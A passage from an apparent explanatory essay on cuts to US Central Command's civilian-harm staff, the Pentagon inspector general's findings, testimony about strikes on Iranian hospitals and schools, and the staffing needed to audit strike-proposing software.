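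The cuts went further in the commands that carry out attacks. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* says that US Central Command, which ran the air campaign against Iran, cut its civilian-harm staff from about ten to one. Its author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for this kind of capacity, but the article also summarises findings by the Pentagon's inspector general. He concluded that the department had not fully carried out any objective of its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm and lacked many of the people and tools needed to follow its own policy. The under secretary responsible, Elbridge Colby, replied that the department was complying with the law because it had named a senior official for the task and the centre still had full-time staff.

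The head of Central Command, Admiral Bradley Cooper, told a Senate committee that the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later, according to Just Security, he told a House committee that he and his team had assessed the reports over the weekend and could match only one, on a school in Minab, to a US strike. Staff can compare reported locations with strike logs over a weekend, but they could hardly have interviewed witnesses or obtained hospital records for that many sites.

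Losing staff would slow the audit described above. If each independent check took two hours, 200 checks would take 400 hours. Ten people could finish in a 40-hour week, while one person would need ten weeks, and the system might be in use throughout.

In a large war, even a fully staffed team might not be able to examine every incident. According to the Department of War, a study that the centre commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses found that large-scale combat may require assessments of overall harm instead of separate inquiries into each strike. A commander could learn from such assessments that civilian deaths in a city had doubled. To find out whether a software fault was responsible, she would still need records of which system, and which version of it, proposed each strike.
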